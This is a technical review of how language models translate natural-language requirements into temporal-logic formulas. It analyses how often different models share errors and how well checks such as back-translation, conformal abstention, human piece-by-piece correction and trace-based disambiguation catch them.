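"The same way" can mean several things. The requirement "Every message is eventually delivered" should become G(message → F delivered). In one of Andresel and colleagues' tests, the open model Qwen2.5-14B wrote G F delivered, which demands deliveries forever even if nobody sends a message. A second model could resemble it in three ways:

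- **Shared error type:** it translates this requirement correctly but writes G F granted for "every request is eventually granted".
- **Shared failure:** it gets this requirement wrong too, but with a different formula, such as (G message) → (F delivered).
- **Shared wrong formula:** it also writes G F delivered, or something equivalent.

When two models both mistranslate a requirement, an engineer who checks whether their formulas are equivalent will notice the failure only if the formulas differ in meaning.

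Most studies publish only averages, which are not enough to show whether models make the same errors. To show that models share error types, researchers need to sort every model's errors into the same categories and publish the counts by model. To show that models fail on the same requirements, they need a record of which requirements each model translated correctly. To show that models produce the same wrong formulas, they need the formulas themselves, written with the same propositions, and a check of whether the wrong ones are equivalent.

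### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two models that err independently will still fail on some of the same requirements. Suppose models A and B each translate 100 requirements and get 20 wrong. If B's errors have nothing to do with A's, B will fail on about a fifth of the 20 requirements that A got wrong, which makes 4 shared failures. Now suppose the results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
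|---|---|---|
| A right | 73 | 7 |
| A wrong | 7 | 13 |

The models share 13 failures instead of 4. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to split such an overlap into two parts. If p and q are the two models' failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of items that both get wrong is

pq + ρ · √(p(1 − p)) · √(q(1 − q))

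If two models fail on fractions p and q of the requirements and their errors are independent, both should fail on a fraction pq. Any overlap beyond that comes from correlation between their errors. With p and q both 0.2, the expected overlap is 0.04. With 13 shared failures in 100 requirements, the correlation ρ is (0.13 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.56.

Accuracy alone is little help in determining whether two models fail on the same requirements. Two models that each fail on 20% of the requirements may share anything from none to all of their failures. Some overlap is certain only when the two failure rates add up to more than 100%. For example, if each model fails on 80% of the requirements, both fail on at least 60% of them.

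Two models can fail on many of the same requirements without sharing a misconception, because some requirements are harder than others. Suppose 20 of the 100 requirements are hard. Each model fails on a hard requirement with a probability of 80% and on an easy one with a probability of 5%, and the two models' errors are independent within each group. On average, each model then gets 16 hard and 4 easy requirements wrong. Both models fail on 12.8 of the hard requirements and 0.2 of the easy ones, which adds up to the 13 shared failures in the table.

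### Codex and Bloom on the same sentences

In an early comparison, Cosler and colleagues ran their nl2spec tool with OpenAI's Codex and the open model Bloom on 36 expert-written sentences, each containing at most five propositions. They queried each model three times per sentence. Codex translated 16 sentences correctly and Bloom 5.

The paper does not report the overlap, but its figures are enough to calculate it. Bloom failed on 11 of the 16 sentences that Codex solved and solved the other 5. It solved no others, so it also failed on all 20 sentences that Codex failed. Independent errors would have produced about 17 shared failures (20 × 31/36), slightly fewer than the observed 20, which is the maximum possible. If Bloom's five successes had fallen on random sentences, the chance of all five being among Codex's 16 would have been about 1%.

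Some of these shared failures probably come from errors in the benchmark. At least three of the sentences Codex failed on have a faulty reference formula, so a model could pass only by reproducing the expert's mistake. Andresel and colleagues found one of the three sentences incomprehensible, and no configuration of their tool produced its reference formula.

Ambiguous sentences have a similar effect. One item reads "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", and its reference formula is G(¬(a ∧ b) → F c), which applies when at least one of a and b is false. Without a near-identical solved example in its prompt, Qwen2.5-14B wrote G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F c), which applies only when both are false. Many readers would choose that reading too. If several models did so, a benchmark that accepts only the reference formula would record a shared error, although none of them had made a mistake. In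 that test, Qwen2.5-14B matched the expert's reading on 50% of the 36 sentences, and accepting other plausible readings raised its score to 64%.

Cosler and colleagues also tested whether one model could help the other. For the 11 sentences that only Codex had solved, they gave Bloom Codex's sub-translations, which are the pieces of formula for individual phrases. Bloom then solved 4 of the 11, including "It is never the case that a and b hold at the same time". In those four cases, Bloom could evidently assemble the formula once it had the right sub-translations. The experiment covered only sentences that Codex had translated correctly, so it doesn't show whether Bloom would also have adopted wrong sub-translations. If it had, passing them from one model to another would lead both to the same wrong formula.

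### Six models on 15 requirements

The most useful recent data come from Newcomb and Ochoa, who tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and NVIDIA, whose model builds on Meta's Llama. They selected 15 time-related requirements from PURE, a public collection of requirements documents. Each model received the same prompt with two solved examples and translated every requirement five times, each time in a fresh session. The researchers graded the resulting 450 formulas by hand.

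| Model | Developer | Correct out of 75 | Requirements it never got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 62 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google | 61 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 56 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 55 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | NVIDIA | 52 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 47 | 2 |

These counts are derived from the rates the paper reports. The best and worst models both came from OpenAI, so a model's developer was a poor guide to its accuracy in this test.

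The next table lists the failures by requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa rated the difficulty themselves before the test.

| Requirement | Rated | Main feature | Wrong out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | simple implication | 0 |
| 2 | easy | simple "always" condition | 1 |
| 3 | easy | simple "until" condition | 1 |
| 4 | medium | implication with X or F | 11 |
| 5 | medium | "always" condition with several propositions | 3 |
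| 6 | medium | manual override, with exceptions | 25 |
| 7 | medium | ambiguous wording | 4 |
| 8 | hard | different roles for different users | 22 |
| 9 | hard | sequence of states | 11 |
| 10 | hard | "until" with several connectives | 0 |
| 11 | hard | ambiguous wording, difficult timing | 1 |
| 12 | hard | many propositions | 4 |
| 13 | very hard | several connected parts | 5 |
| 14 | very hard | difficult timing | 10 |
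| 15 | very hard | difficult timing | 16 |

These rates imply 114 wrong formulas, but the rates by model imply 117, so the paper contains a small error. Either way, the failures are concentrated in requirements 6 and 8, which account for 47 of the 114 (41%), while an even spread would give them about 15. The researchers' difficulty ratings did not predict this pattern, since models got 36% of the translations wrong for "medium" requirements and 25% for "hard" ones.

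The failures that persisted over all five trials are even more concentrated. There are 90 combinations of a model and a requirement, and in 8 of them the model never produced a correct formula. All 8 involve requirement 6, 8 or 15. The published rates even determine how many successes the individual models had, though not which model had which number:

| Requirement | Correct formulas per model, out of 5, from best to worst |
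|---|---|
| 6 | 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8 | 5, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 15 | 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 0 |

Four models never got requirement 6 right, and three never got requirement 8 right. No developer had more than two models in the test, so both failures occurred in models from at least two developers.

The four models that always failed on requirement 6 form six pairs, and the three that always failed on requirement 8 form three more, so there are nine cases in which two models share an unsolved requirement. If each model's unsolved requirements had been chosen at random from the 15, as in the example of models A and B, the expected number of such cases would be about 1.7.

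These models shared failures across developers, but there was no requirement that all of them failed to translate. One model translated requirement 6 correctly in four of five attempts, and one, possibly the same model, translated requirement 8 correctly every time. Even five failures in a row don't prove that a model can't translate a requirement, since a model with a one-in-six chance of success on each attempt would fail five times in a row about 40% of the time.

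Fifteen requirements are also very few, and a different selection could have produced very different results. Without requirements 6 and 8, only one model-requirement pair would have failed every time, and there would be no overlap between models.

#### What the graders counted as errors

Newcomb and Ochoa assigned at least one kind of error to every formula that they judged incorrect:

| Error | Count |
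|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A proposition is badly formulated | 29 |
| The formula can be true although the requirement is violated | 23 |
| An expected temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| The list of propositions includes some that the formula does not use | 12 |
| A proposition is worded negatively | 8 |
| The formula contains an implication that the requirement does not | 7 |
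| An operator is misused | 6 |
| The syntax is wrong | 2 |

The counts add up to 137 because some formulas had several errors. The counts combine all six models, so they can't show whether models from different developers make the same types of error.

Over a third of the marks (49) concern the propositions rather than the logic. Some of these faults need not affect what a formula requires. For example, a proposition may be defined but never used, or it may be "connection unsuccessful" when negating "connection successful" would be tidier. No formula that the researchers judged correct had any of the listed errors, so they may have rejected some formulas with the right meaning.

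The grading could also create shared failures. If the graders held to one strict reading of a requirement, they would reject every translation based on another reading. The paper reports no measure of agreement between graders. The common prompt is another possible source of shared failures, because it gave all six models the same two examples.

#### A call with one speaker

Under Requirement 8, only the user who started a phone call may talk. The models' translations often covered either the speaker or the listeners, but not both.

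For a given user, let s mean that the user started the call, t that they may talk, and l that they may listen. The complete rule is G((s → t) ∧ (¬s → (l ∧ ¬t))). A model that omits the condition for listeners might write G(s → t), and one that omits the condition for the speaker might write G(¬s → (l ∧ ¬t)). The table compares the formulas on traces where s, t and l stay constant.

| Situation | Complete rule | G(s → t) | G(¬s → (l ∧ ¬t)) |
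|---|---|---|---|
| The user started the call but may not talk. | false | false | true |
| The user did not start the call but may talk and listen. | false | true | false |

Both shortened formulas are too weak, but they miss different violations. Two models that omit different users would therefore make the same kind of error but produce formulas that are not equivalent, which an equivalence check would detect. If both models omit the listeners in this way, their formulas are equivalent and the check does not detect the error. Newcomb and Ochoa report both omissions but not how often each occurred or which models were responsible. Some of the 22 rejected formulas may also be correct under the model's own definitions of its propositions.

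#### Did the models write the same wrong formulas?

Newcomb and Ochoa do not report how many wrong formulas several models shared. The closest evidence is for requirement 6, the manual override, where they report that formulas across models often had the implication in the wrong direction and call GPT-5 mini's formula representative. This suggests that some wrong formulas were similar, but similar formulas can still differ in meaning.

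The researchers have published their data, so someone could do the count. It would take some manual work, because the propositions differ between sessions. Suppose one model writes ¬c, where c stands for "connection successful", and another writes u for "connection unsuccessful". A model checker treats c and u as unrelated unless someone specifies that u means ¬c.

Comparing only the shape of the formulas would miss many matches. Newcomb and Ochoa compared the shapes of each model's own five attempts, ignoring the choice of letters and unnecessary brackets, and scored the share of pairs that matched. If three attempts have one shape and the other two have another, 4 of the 10 pairs match, and the score is 0.4. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.67. GPT-5.2 scored lowest, at 0.37, although it was the most accurate of the six models. It often expressed the same meaning in different ways,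 so two different models could easily express the same wrong meaning in different forms.

### Error types across developers

Danso and colleagues attribute misplaced operators and confusion of G and F to their OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in general, without counts for each model. Their results do show, at least for past operators, whether each model's wrong formulas were more often too weak or too strong. Among formulas wrong in only one direction, the share that was too weak was 54–58% for the three Google models, 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 44–54% for the OpenAI models. No developer's models had a strong tendency in either direction. The paper labels the two directions inconsistently, but swapping the labels would leave the balance about the same.

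The paper does not show which sentences each model got wrong, so the overlap between their errors is unknown. For future operators, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on about 39% of its checkable translations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 45% and GPT-4o on 48%. All three would fail together on about 8% of the sentences if their errors were independent, and on about 39% if Claude and GPT-4o failed wherever Gemini did. Anyone using the three models to check one another would need to know which figure is closer to the truth.

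Better evidence of a shared error type comes from strategic logics, which describe what groups of agents can bring about. Aruta and colleagues tested two OpenAI models and four small open models from the Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Of their 218 test sentences, 31 had two readings, and a system had to give both. For example, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" can mean that each rover can guarantee this alone or that the rovers can guarantee it as a team.

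All the systems did worse on sentences with two readings. On sentences with one reading, the leading systems and the fine-tuned ones were right 85–88% of the time. On those with two, GPT-5.4 was right 68% of the time, and the fine-tuned models were right 63% (Qwen-Coder-7B), 33% (Qwen-3B) and 27% (Mistral-7B) of the time. The typical error was to give only one reading or to merge both into a single formula.

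Part of the drop was inevitable, because a system that must write two formulas has two chances to fail. If it got each one right 87% of the time, independently, it would get both right 76% of the time. With only 31 sentences, GPT-5.4's 68% is not clearly lower than that. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B did score clearly lower, so they had difficulty with double readings beyond the extra chance to fail. The gap between the two Qwen models was much larger than the gap between Qwen-Coder-7B and GPT-5.4. The fine-tuned models all learned from the same 765 examples, which could lead them to make the same errors regardless of who developed them.

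The same study found a more specific shared error when models acted as judges. Aruta and colleagues asked six models whether translations matched the reference. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 both rejected 1,167 translations that Llama 3.3 70B accepted. Human experts reviewed some of these, agreeing with Llama 160 times and with the OpenAI models 26 times. Nearly all the disputed translations had only renamed a proposition, such as from "discharged" to "patient_discharged", which the instructions allowed.

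GPT-5.2 made many of the same errors as GPT-5.4, so an engineer using it to check GPT-5.4's verdicts would have missed many mistakes. But not every OpenAI model made so many of these errors. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on 73% of the audited translations, compared with 57% for GPT-5.4 and 51% for GPT-5.2. Google's open model Gemma 2 27B agreed with them on only 59%.

### Correlated errors in other tasks

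Research on other tasks has measured overlap in models' errors on a much larger scale. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) then measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, which is analogous to two models producing the same wrong formula.

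| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Having the same developer explained only a little of this agreement. After allowing for accuracy and other known features of the models, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on the leaderboard. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

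Models from different companies may also be the same underlying model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

Right-or-wrong scoring would miss this kind of agreement because it treats all wrong answers alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes CAPA, a measure that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities models assign to each option and corrects for accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, that study too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

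The multiple-choice percentages do not carry over to temporal logic. A question on HELM has three wrong options, and the test writer may have chosen one because it is tempting. A requirement has infinitely many wrong translations, so two models that picked wrong formulas at random would almost never agree. But few mistakes are plausible. For example, the string G a → c U b has only five possible trees, and a model that leaves out G has few other choices to make. Different models may therefore often produce the same wrong formula.

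A faulty answer key distorts both kinds of test, because two models that give the correct answer then appear to share an error.

#### Does a second developer help?

Gorbett and colleagues studied whether combining models from different families helps. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always give the same wrong answer.

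Their comparison of families uses probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, rather than the models' written answers. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another kind of probe, this share was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%), although the correlation was again lower across families.

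The formula for overlap shows why the effect is so small. If two models each get 20 of 100 requirements wrong, they share 9.8 failures at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2 at a correlation of 0.26. If the model from the other family is slightly weaker and gets 25 wrong, the overlap at 0.26 rises to 9.5. A second model's accuracy can therefore matter as much as its developer when choosing one.

Adding many models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as a panel of judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

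A second model should be somewhat more useful for checking translations than for checking answers to true-or-false questions, because two wrong formulas can differ, which reveals an error. The size of this advantage depends on how often wrong formulas match, which was not measured in any of the translation studies discussed here.

The overlap between models' errors may also change as models improve. The six models in Newcomb and Ochoa's test date from 2025, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes. If the pattern found by Kim and colleagues also holds for formulas, the remaining mistakes will be more alike. Suppose two future models each get only 5 of 100 requirements wrong, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. They would share about 4 failures, fewer than the 13 shared by models A and B in the example. But the second model would get right only about one of the first model's 5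 failures, whereas B got 7 of A's 20 right.

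## Which checks catch which errors

A second model may repeat the first one's mistakes, so engineers need other ways to check a translation. They can ask the same model several times, turn the formula back into English, inspect it piece by piece, judge example traces, or test it on a system. Each check misses some errors, and formulas that are too weak are especially likely to go unnoticed.

### Repeated sampling and translation back into English

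SCP-NL2TL, the system that Wang and colleagues tested with GPT-5.2, scores each translation by how doubtful it looks and withholds those with high scores, but it does not correct them. It needs only the instruction and the translator's formulas, so it can work with any model.

One part of the score comes from repeated sampling. The model translates the instruction five times, and a program groups the formulas that it recognises as equivalent. This part is 1 minus the share of formulas in the largest group, so it is 0 if all five agree and 0.4 if only three agree.

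The other part comes from back-translation. GPT-5.2 receives the formula without the instruction and describes it in English. GPT-5.4 then compares this description with the instruction and marks logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning, each from 0 to 100. The score is 1 minus the average mark divided by 100, and a malformed formula automatically scores 1.

For example, GPT-5.2 wrote G[3,12](prop_1 → prop_2) where the reference was G(prop_1 → G[3,12] prop_2). In the back-translation, the whole rule applied between 3 and 12 time units from now. The judge gave it 95, 70, 40 and 68, with the 40 for time constraints. The resulting score was 0.318, and the system withheld the formula.

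Wang and colleagues average the two scores and evaluate the average by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong translation scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scores would give 1.

| Logic | Repeated sampling | Back-translation | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 0.655 | 0.634 | 0.706 |
| LTL | 0.606 | 0.693 | 0.712 |
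| SpaTiaL | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.920 |

On STL and LTL, the combined score ranks a correct translation and a wrong one in the right order about 71% of the time.

Among the STL translations, 77.8% were wrong when the samples disagreed and 37.5% were wrong when they agreed, so disagreement is a useful warning but agreement is only weak evidence that a translation is correct. About half of all the translations were wrong, which implies that roughly a quarter were inconsistent and that more than half of the errors occurred when all five samples agreed. Some of these errors may be defensible readings that the model produced every time but the benchmark marked wrong. Back-translation helped only a little with the consistent translations, where its AUROC was 0.600.

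The checks worked worst on the simplest LTL instructions, where almost all the errors were wrong operators or wrong scopes. Their combined AUROC was 0.580 on these instructions and 0.812 on instructions with four or more propositions. Wang and colleagues explain that a few operators can seem plausible in either arrangement.

Back-translation can also reintroduce an ambiguity that the formula had resolved. GPT-5.2 translated "if at some time (prop_1), never (prop_2)" as (F prop_1) → G ¬prop_2, which forbids prop_2 from the start of the trace if prop_1 ever happens. In the back-translation, if prop_1 eventually happens, prop_2 does not happen "from now on". Someone who wanted the ban to begin with prop_1 could easily take "now" to mean the moment prop_1 happens. The judge rated this description highly, and the system accepted the formula.

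#### When the system accepts a formula

To decide which scores are low enough, the system needs a calibration set of translations already known to be right or wrong. The user chooses a limit on how often the system may accept a wrong formula, such as 10% of all instructions. The system then looks for the highest threshold at which

(number of wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (number of calibration examples + 1) ≤ limit

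With 200 examples and a limit of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong formulas. The system accepts new translations that score at or below the threshold and abstains on the rest. If too many wrong formulas share the lowest score, no threshold meets the limit, so the system accepts nothing.

The limit is a percentage of all instructions, including those on which the system abstains. On STL, the system accepted 34.7% of the translations under a 10% limit. If it reached that limit, about 29% of the accepted formulas were wrong (10 / 34.7). This is lower than the 48% error rate without any check, but much higher than an engineer might expect from a "10% limit". At the same limit, a perfect score would have let the system accept about 62% of the translations, and a random one about 21%.

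On LTL, the system accepted nothing at a 10% limit when all instructions were pooled. For the simplest instructions alone, the lowest limit it could guarantee was 18.4%.

The guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets, and only if new instructions resemble the calibration examples. A filter therefore rejects instructions that look unusual before the model translates them, but it misses some differences from the calibration examples. When Wang and colleagues set the STL threshold on instructions with at least four propositions and applied it to instructions with three, 15.1% of the instructions led to an accepted wrong formula, with or without the filter.

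ConformalNL2LTL, a 2025 system, uses related statistics while it writes the formula. According to Wang and colleagues, it builds the formula by answering a series of questions and passes uncertain decisions to a stronger model or the user, so it can guarantee a chosen success rate.

#### Would a judge from another developer help?

In the STL and LTL tests, the translator, the back-translator and the judge were all OpenAI models, so the results cannot show what a judge from another model family would add. Wang and colleagues tried different ways of using the same judge on STL. Comparing the formula directly with the instruction gave an AUROC of 0.630, asking a single question gave 0.635, and averaging three judge-based scores gave 0.656. They suggest that averaging helped only a little because the errors were correlated.

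In the SpaTiaL test, the translator and the judges came from different model families. OpenAI models reviewed a fine-tuned Llama model's translations of the instructions, with an AUROC of 0.920. But the logic, the prompts and the translator's training also differed from the other tests, and only about 15% of the translations were wrong. Any of these differences could explain the higher score. A fair comparison would give the same formulas to two equally capable judges, one from the translator's family and one from another.

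### Asking the model to revise its answer

A check that takes less effort is to ask the model to review its answer. Danso and colleagues gave each model one chance to revise its first formula, without telling it whether the formula was right. They describe the improvement as moderate.

In their smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of equivalent formulas rose in three of four conditions and fell in one. The percentages match the following numbers of correct formulas among those that the model checker could compare:

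| Sentences | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Security, with a list of propositions | 17 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Security, without a list | 17 of 36 | 14 of 35 |
| General, with a list | 25 of 54 | 27 of 53 |
| General, without a list | 25 of 52 | 25 of 51 |
| Total | 84 of 174 | 85 of 171 |

The number of correct formulas rose by one after revision. The totals don't show how many wrong formulas the model fixed or how many correct ones it made wrong, so revision may still have changed many answers.

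This kind of revision unsurprisingly does little, because the model has no new information. If it misread "unless" the first time, it will probably misread it again. It might be better at noticing slips, such as a missing bracket, but Danso and colleagues do not report which types of error the models corrected.

### Correcting a translation piece by piece

People can supply the missing information. The nl2spec tool of Cosler and colleagues returns a complete formula along with its sub-translations, which pair phrases of the requirement with pieces of the formula. By default, it shows the version that wins a vote over several queries and offers the others as alternatives. The user can add, change or delete sub-translations, and the model then writes a new formula using the corrected list. This repeats until the user is satisfied.

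With Codex, the tool correctly translated 16 of the 36 expert-written sentences at the first attempt and 31 after corrections. The 15 repaired translations took an average of 1.86 rounds of correction, and none took more than three.

Cosler and colleagues made these corrections themselves. They knew what each expert had meant and counted only that meaning as correct. Their result therefore shows that someone who knows the right answer can usually get the tool to produce it, but not how many errors an ordinary user would notice.

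The success of the repairs also depends on the model, which has to combine the corrected pieces. A later comparison by Andresel and colleagues lists results for nl2spec with GPT-3.5, where corrections raised the score from 33.3% (12 sentences) to 58.3% (21 sentences), compared with 86.1% for Codex.

This method works well for errors that are visible in a single piece, such as the "and" in G(a ∧ b), which the tool wrote for "whenever a holds, b holds as well". It also helped with "in the next two steps", where a user can replace X X b with b ∨ X b.

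Scope errors are harder to find this way because a formula can be wrong even when each of its parts is right. A user has to read the complete formula to notice an error like the missing brackets in the prompt's own example, G a → c U b.

Missing conditions are also easy to overlook. If the sub-translations omit the rule that EMCON forbids the manual override, the user can notice this only by comparing them with the requirement.

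### Checking the tree and testing it on a design

*Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) presents SYNTHTL, which was developed for hardware and addresses the assembly problem. SYNTHTL breaks a specification into a tree. One rule in the case study has the form G(A → X B), where A is a condition about a read operation and B requires the output to match the data being read. A and B are separate parts of the tree, and A is split further.

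A language model suggests how to divide the text and how to translate each part, and a person approves or corrects the suggestions. A program, rather than a language model, then inserts the approved parts into one another, so brackets cannot disappear at that stage. A scope error can still occur within one part, but the reviewer sees it in a formula with only a few symbols.

Mendoza and colleagues tested the system on three specifications for a bus, the part of a chip that carries data between components. The specifications had 268 to 643 words, and the correct formulas had 351 to 490 symbols. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each translated all three.

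| Specification and model | Parts in the final tree | Inspections | Formulas corrected | Divisions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, GPT-3.5 | 56 | 96 | 18 | 11 |
| Controller, GPT-4 | 58 | 92 | 17 | 12 |
| Worker, GPT-3.5 | 48 | 94 | 21 | 2 |
| Worker, GPT-4 | 47 | 81 | 16 | 0 |
| Arbiter, GPT-3.5 | 58 | 107 | 26 | 8 |
| Arbiter, GPT-4 | 61 | 117 | 25 | 12 |

SYNTHTL queried the model three times for each part, but the reviewer still had to correct 16 to 26 formulas per specification. All six final formulas were correct.

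The test assumed a reviewer who recognised every mistake, guided by the correct formulas from earlier work. It therefore measured how much work such a reviewer has, but not how many errors a real reviewer would miss. The parts were short, averaging 2–3% of the length of the complete formula.

Mendoza and colleagues gave nl2spec correct pieces and had the language model assemble them. The model failed in all six cases, so correct pieces do not guarantee a correct formula, at least at this length.

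#### What the design can reveal

Once the reviewer has approved the tree, a model checker tests the formula on the chip design. If the formula fails, SYNTHTL lists the parts that may be responsible. To test these lists, Mendoza and colleagues inserted an extra G, X or ¬ at random places in correct trees. They kept the 250 cases in which the change made the formula fail on a correct design. The full list always included the faulty part but covered well over half of the tree. A shorter list covered 38.5% of the tree and included the faulty part in 97.1% of cases.

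These figures don't cover errors that leave the formula true on the design, such as writing (G request) → (F grant) instead of G(request → F grant). A vacuity check catches only some of these errors.

Testing on the design can even hide a fault. SYNTHTL lets the reviewer approve several readings of an ambiguous phrase, then searches for the strictest combination that the design satisfies. For example, the reviewer might approve both G(request → X grant) and G(request → F grant) when the customer needs a grant at the next step. If the design takes three steps to grant a request, the search discards the stricter formula and returns the looser one, so nobody learns that the grant comes too late.

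### Structured English and example traces

*Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a system in which the language model writes structured English instead of LTL. A program with fixed rules then produces the formula, as in Req2LTL. One of ARTEMIS's formats, FRETish, has separate fields for when a rule applies, what triggers it, how soon the response must come and what the response is. A rule for an autopilot reads "while !standby & support & !fail, upon limit, at next point pullup".

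The format forces the model to choose between meanings that ordinary English leaves open. "Upon limit" triggers the rule when the limit condition first becomes true, while "whenever limit" triggers it every time the condition is true. Timing options include "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually". The program places the operators, so the model can't misplace a bracket, but it can still choose the wrong field or option.

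Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements for ventilators, aircraft, robots and other systems. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded on 1.57 times as many requirements as the best competing method, and with GPT-4.1, on 1.43 times as many. But a requirement counted as a success if at least one of ten candidate formulas matched a formula that experts considered plausible, so someone still has to find the right candidate.

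#### Choosing between candidates

ARTEMIS does this by showing the user traces on which the candidates disagree. The user says whether the requirement allows each trace, and the system discards the candidates that give a different answer. Here is how this could work for "every request is eventually granted":

| Candidate | Request at 0, grant at 2, then nothing | Requests at 0 and 2, grant at 1, then nothing |
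|---|---|---|
| G(request → F grant) | true | false |
| (G request) → (F grant) | true | true |
| G(request → X grant) | false | false |
| G F grant | false | false |

The requirement allows the trace in the first column, which eliminates the last two candidates. It forbids the other trace, which eliminates (G request) → (F grant), so two answers are enough to pick one of the four candidates.

The system looks for traces that split the remaining candidates in half, so the number of questions usually grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. It also asks about one part of the requirement at a time, which keeps the traces short and simple. In the tests, no requirement needed more than 11 traces, compared with up to 93 for an older system, LTLTalk. On average, though, LTLTalk needed only 1.74 times as many.

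Unlike a test on the design, showing the user traces that distinguish the candidate formulas can expose a formula that is too weak, because the user sees behaviour that it wrongly allows. This works only if the correct formula is among the candidates. If all the candidates share an error, no trace will distinguish them on that point. For 14.22% of the requirements, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no plausible formula in 1,000 attempts.

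Mendoza and colleagues also simulated the user with a program that answered according to an expert's formula, and made sure that a plausible formula was always available. Real users make mistakes. Even with an error rate of 3%, similar to that of the best groups in the surveys by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, and assuming independent mistakes, a user has about a 72% chance of answering all 11 questions correctly.

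### Parsers, solved examples and contradictions

LTLGuard, a tool by Andresel and colleagues, combines several automatic aids for small models. It adds similar solved examples to the prompt and restricts the model's output to the grammar of LTL. If a formula is still malformed, a parser sends error messages back to the model. The table shows the percentage of correct translations for 70 requirements, with the percentage of well-formed outputs in brackets.

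| Model | Grammar only | Grammar and parser messages | Grammar and similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 (97.1) | 52.8 (98.5) | 75.7 (95.7) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.1 (85.7) | 28.5 (85.7) | 67.1 (92.8) |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 (15.7) | 7.1 (42.8) | 38.5 (87.1) |
| Phi-3 Mini | 15.7 (55.7) | 13.0 (65.7) | 60.0 (90.0) |

Parser messages did little to correct the meaning of translations. With Mistral-7B, they nearly tripled the share of well-formed formulas but produced only one more correct translation. A parser checks only syntax, so it cannot detect a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

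The solved examples helped far more, but they prevent errors rather than detect them, and they work best when the library contains the same pattern. On the 36 nl2spec sentences, the best configuration scored 75.0% with overlapping examples in the library and 50.0% without them. The model also copies the library's interpretations. When Andresel and colleagues changed the formula stored with an example, the translation changed to match, so one wrong formula in the library could cause errors in the translations of many requirements.

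#### Looking for contradictions

LTLGuard's last check tests whether any trace can satisfy all the formulas together. Andresel and colleagues tried it on three requirements that really do conflict: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The tool translated them as

G(request → F grant) ∧ G ¬grant ∧ F request

and correctly reported that no trace satisfies this.

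They then reworded the second requirement in five ways. For "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G ¬request, which forbids requests instead of grants. This formula also contradicts F request, so the alarm exposed a translation error. But the requirements conflict even when translated correctly, so an engineer who saw only the alarm might blame the requirements and overlook the mistranslation.

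When the requirements included "requests are never granted", one configuration translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". A trace then has to satisfy only one of the formulas, so the contradiction disappears.

A formula that is too weak can have the same effect. If the first requirement were translated as (G request) → (F grant), a trace with a single request and no grants would satisfy all three formulas. So the check is better at finding formulas that are too strong. Three requirements are too few to estimate how often it finds them.

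### Error types and checks

In the table below, "measured" means researchers tested the check on errors of that type, and "one case" means they report a single example. "Inferred" entries follow from how the check works. Danso and colleagues don't break down their self-revision results by error type, so the effect of self-revision on each type is unknown.

| Check | Wrong scope | Faulty implication | Wrong temporal operator | Past and future confused |
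|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser or grammar | misses it (inferred) | misses it (inferred) | misses it (inferred) | misses it (inferred) |
| Self-revision | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Repeated sampling with back-translation | weak on short LTL instructions (measured) | may catch it (inferred) | weak on short LTL instructions (measured) | may catch it (inferred) |
| Human review of separate pieces | often misses it (inferred) | catches "and" for "if-then" (one case), may miss an absent condition (inferred) | catches a wrong step count (one case) | may catch it (inferred) |
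| Human review of a tree | may catch it (inferred) | may catch it (inferred) | may catch it (inferred) | may catch it (inferred) |
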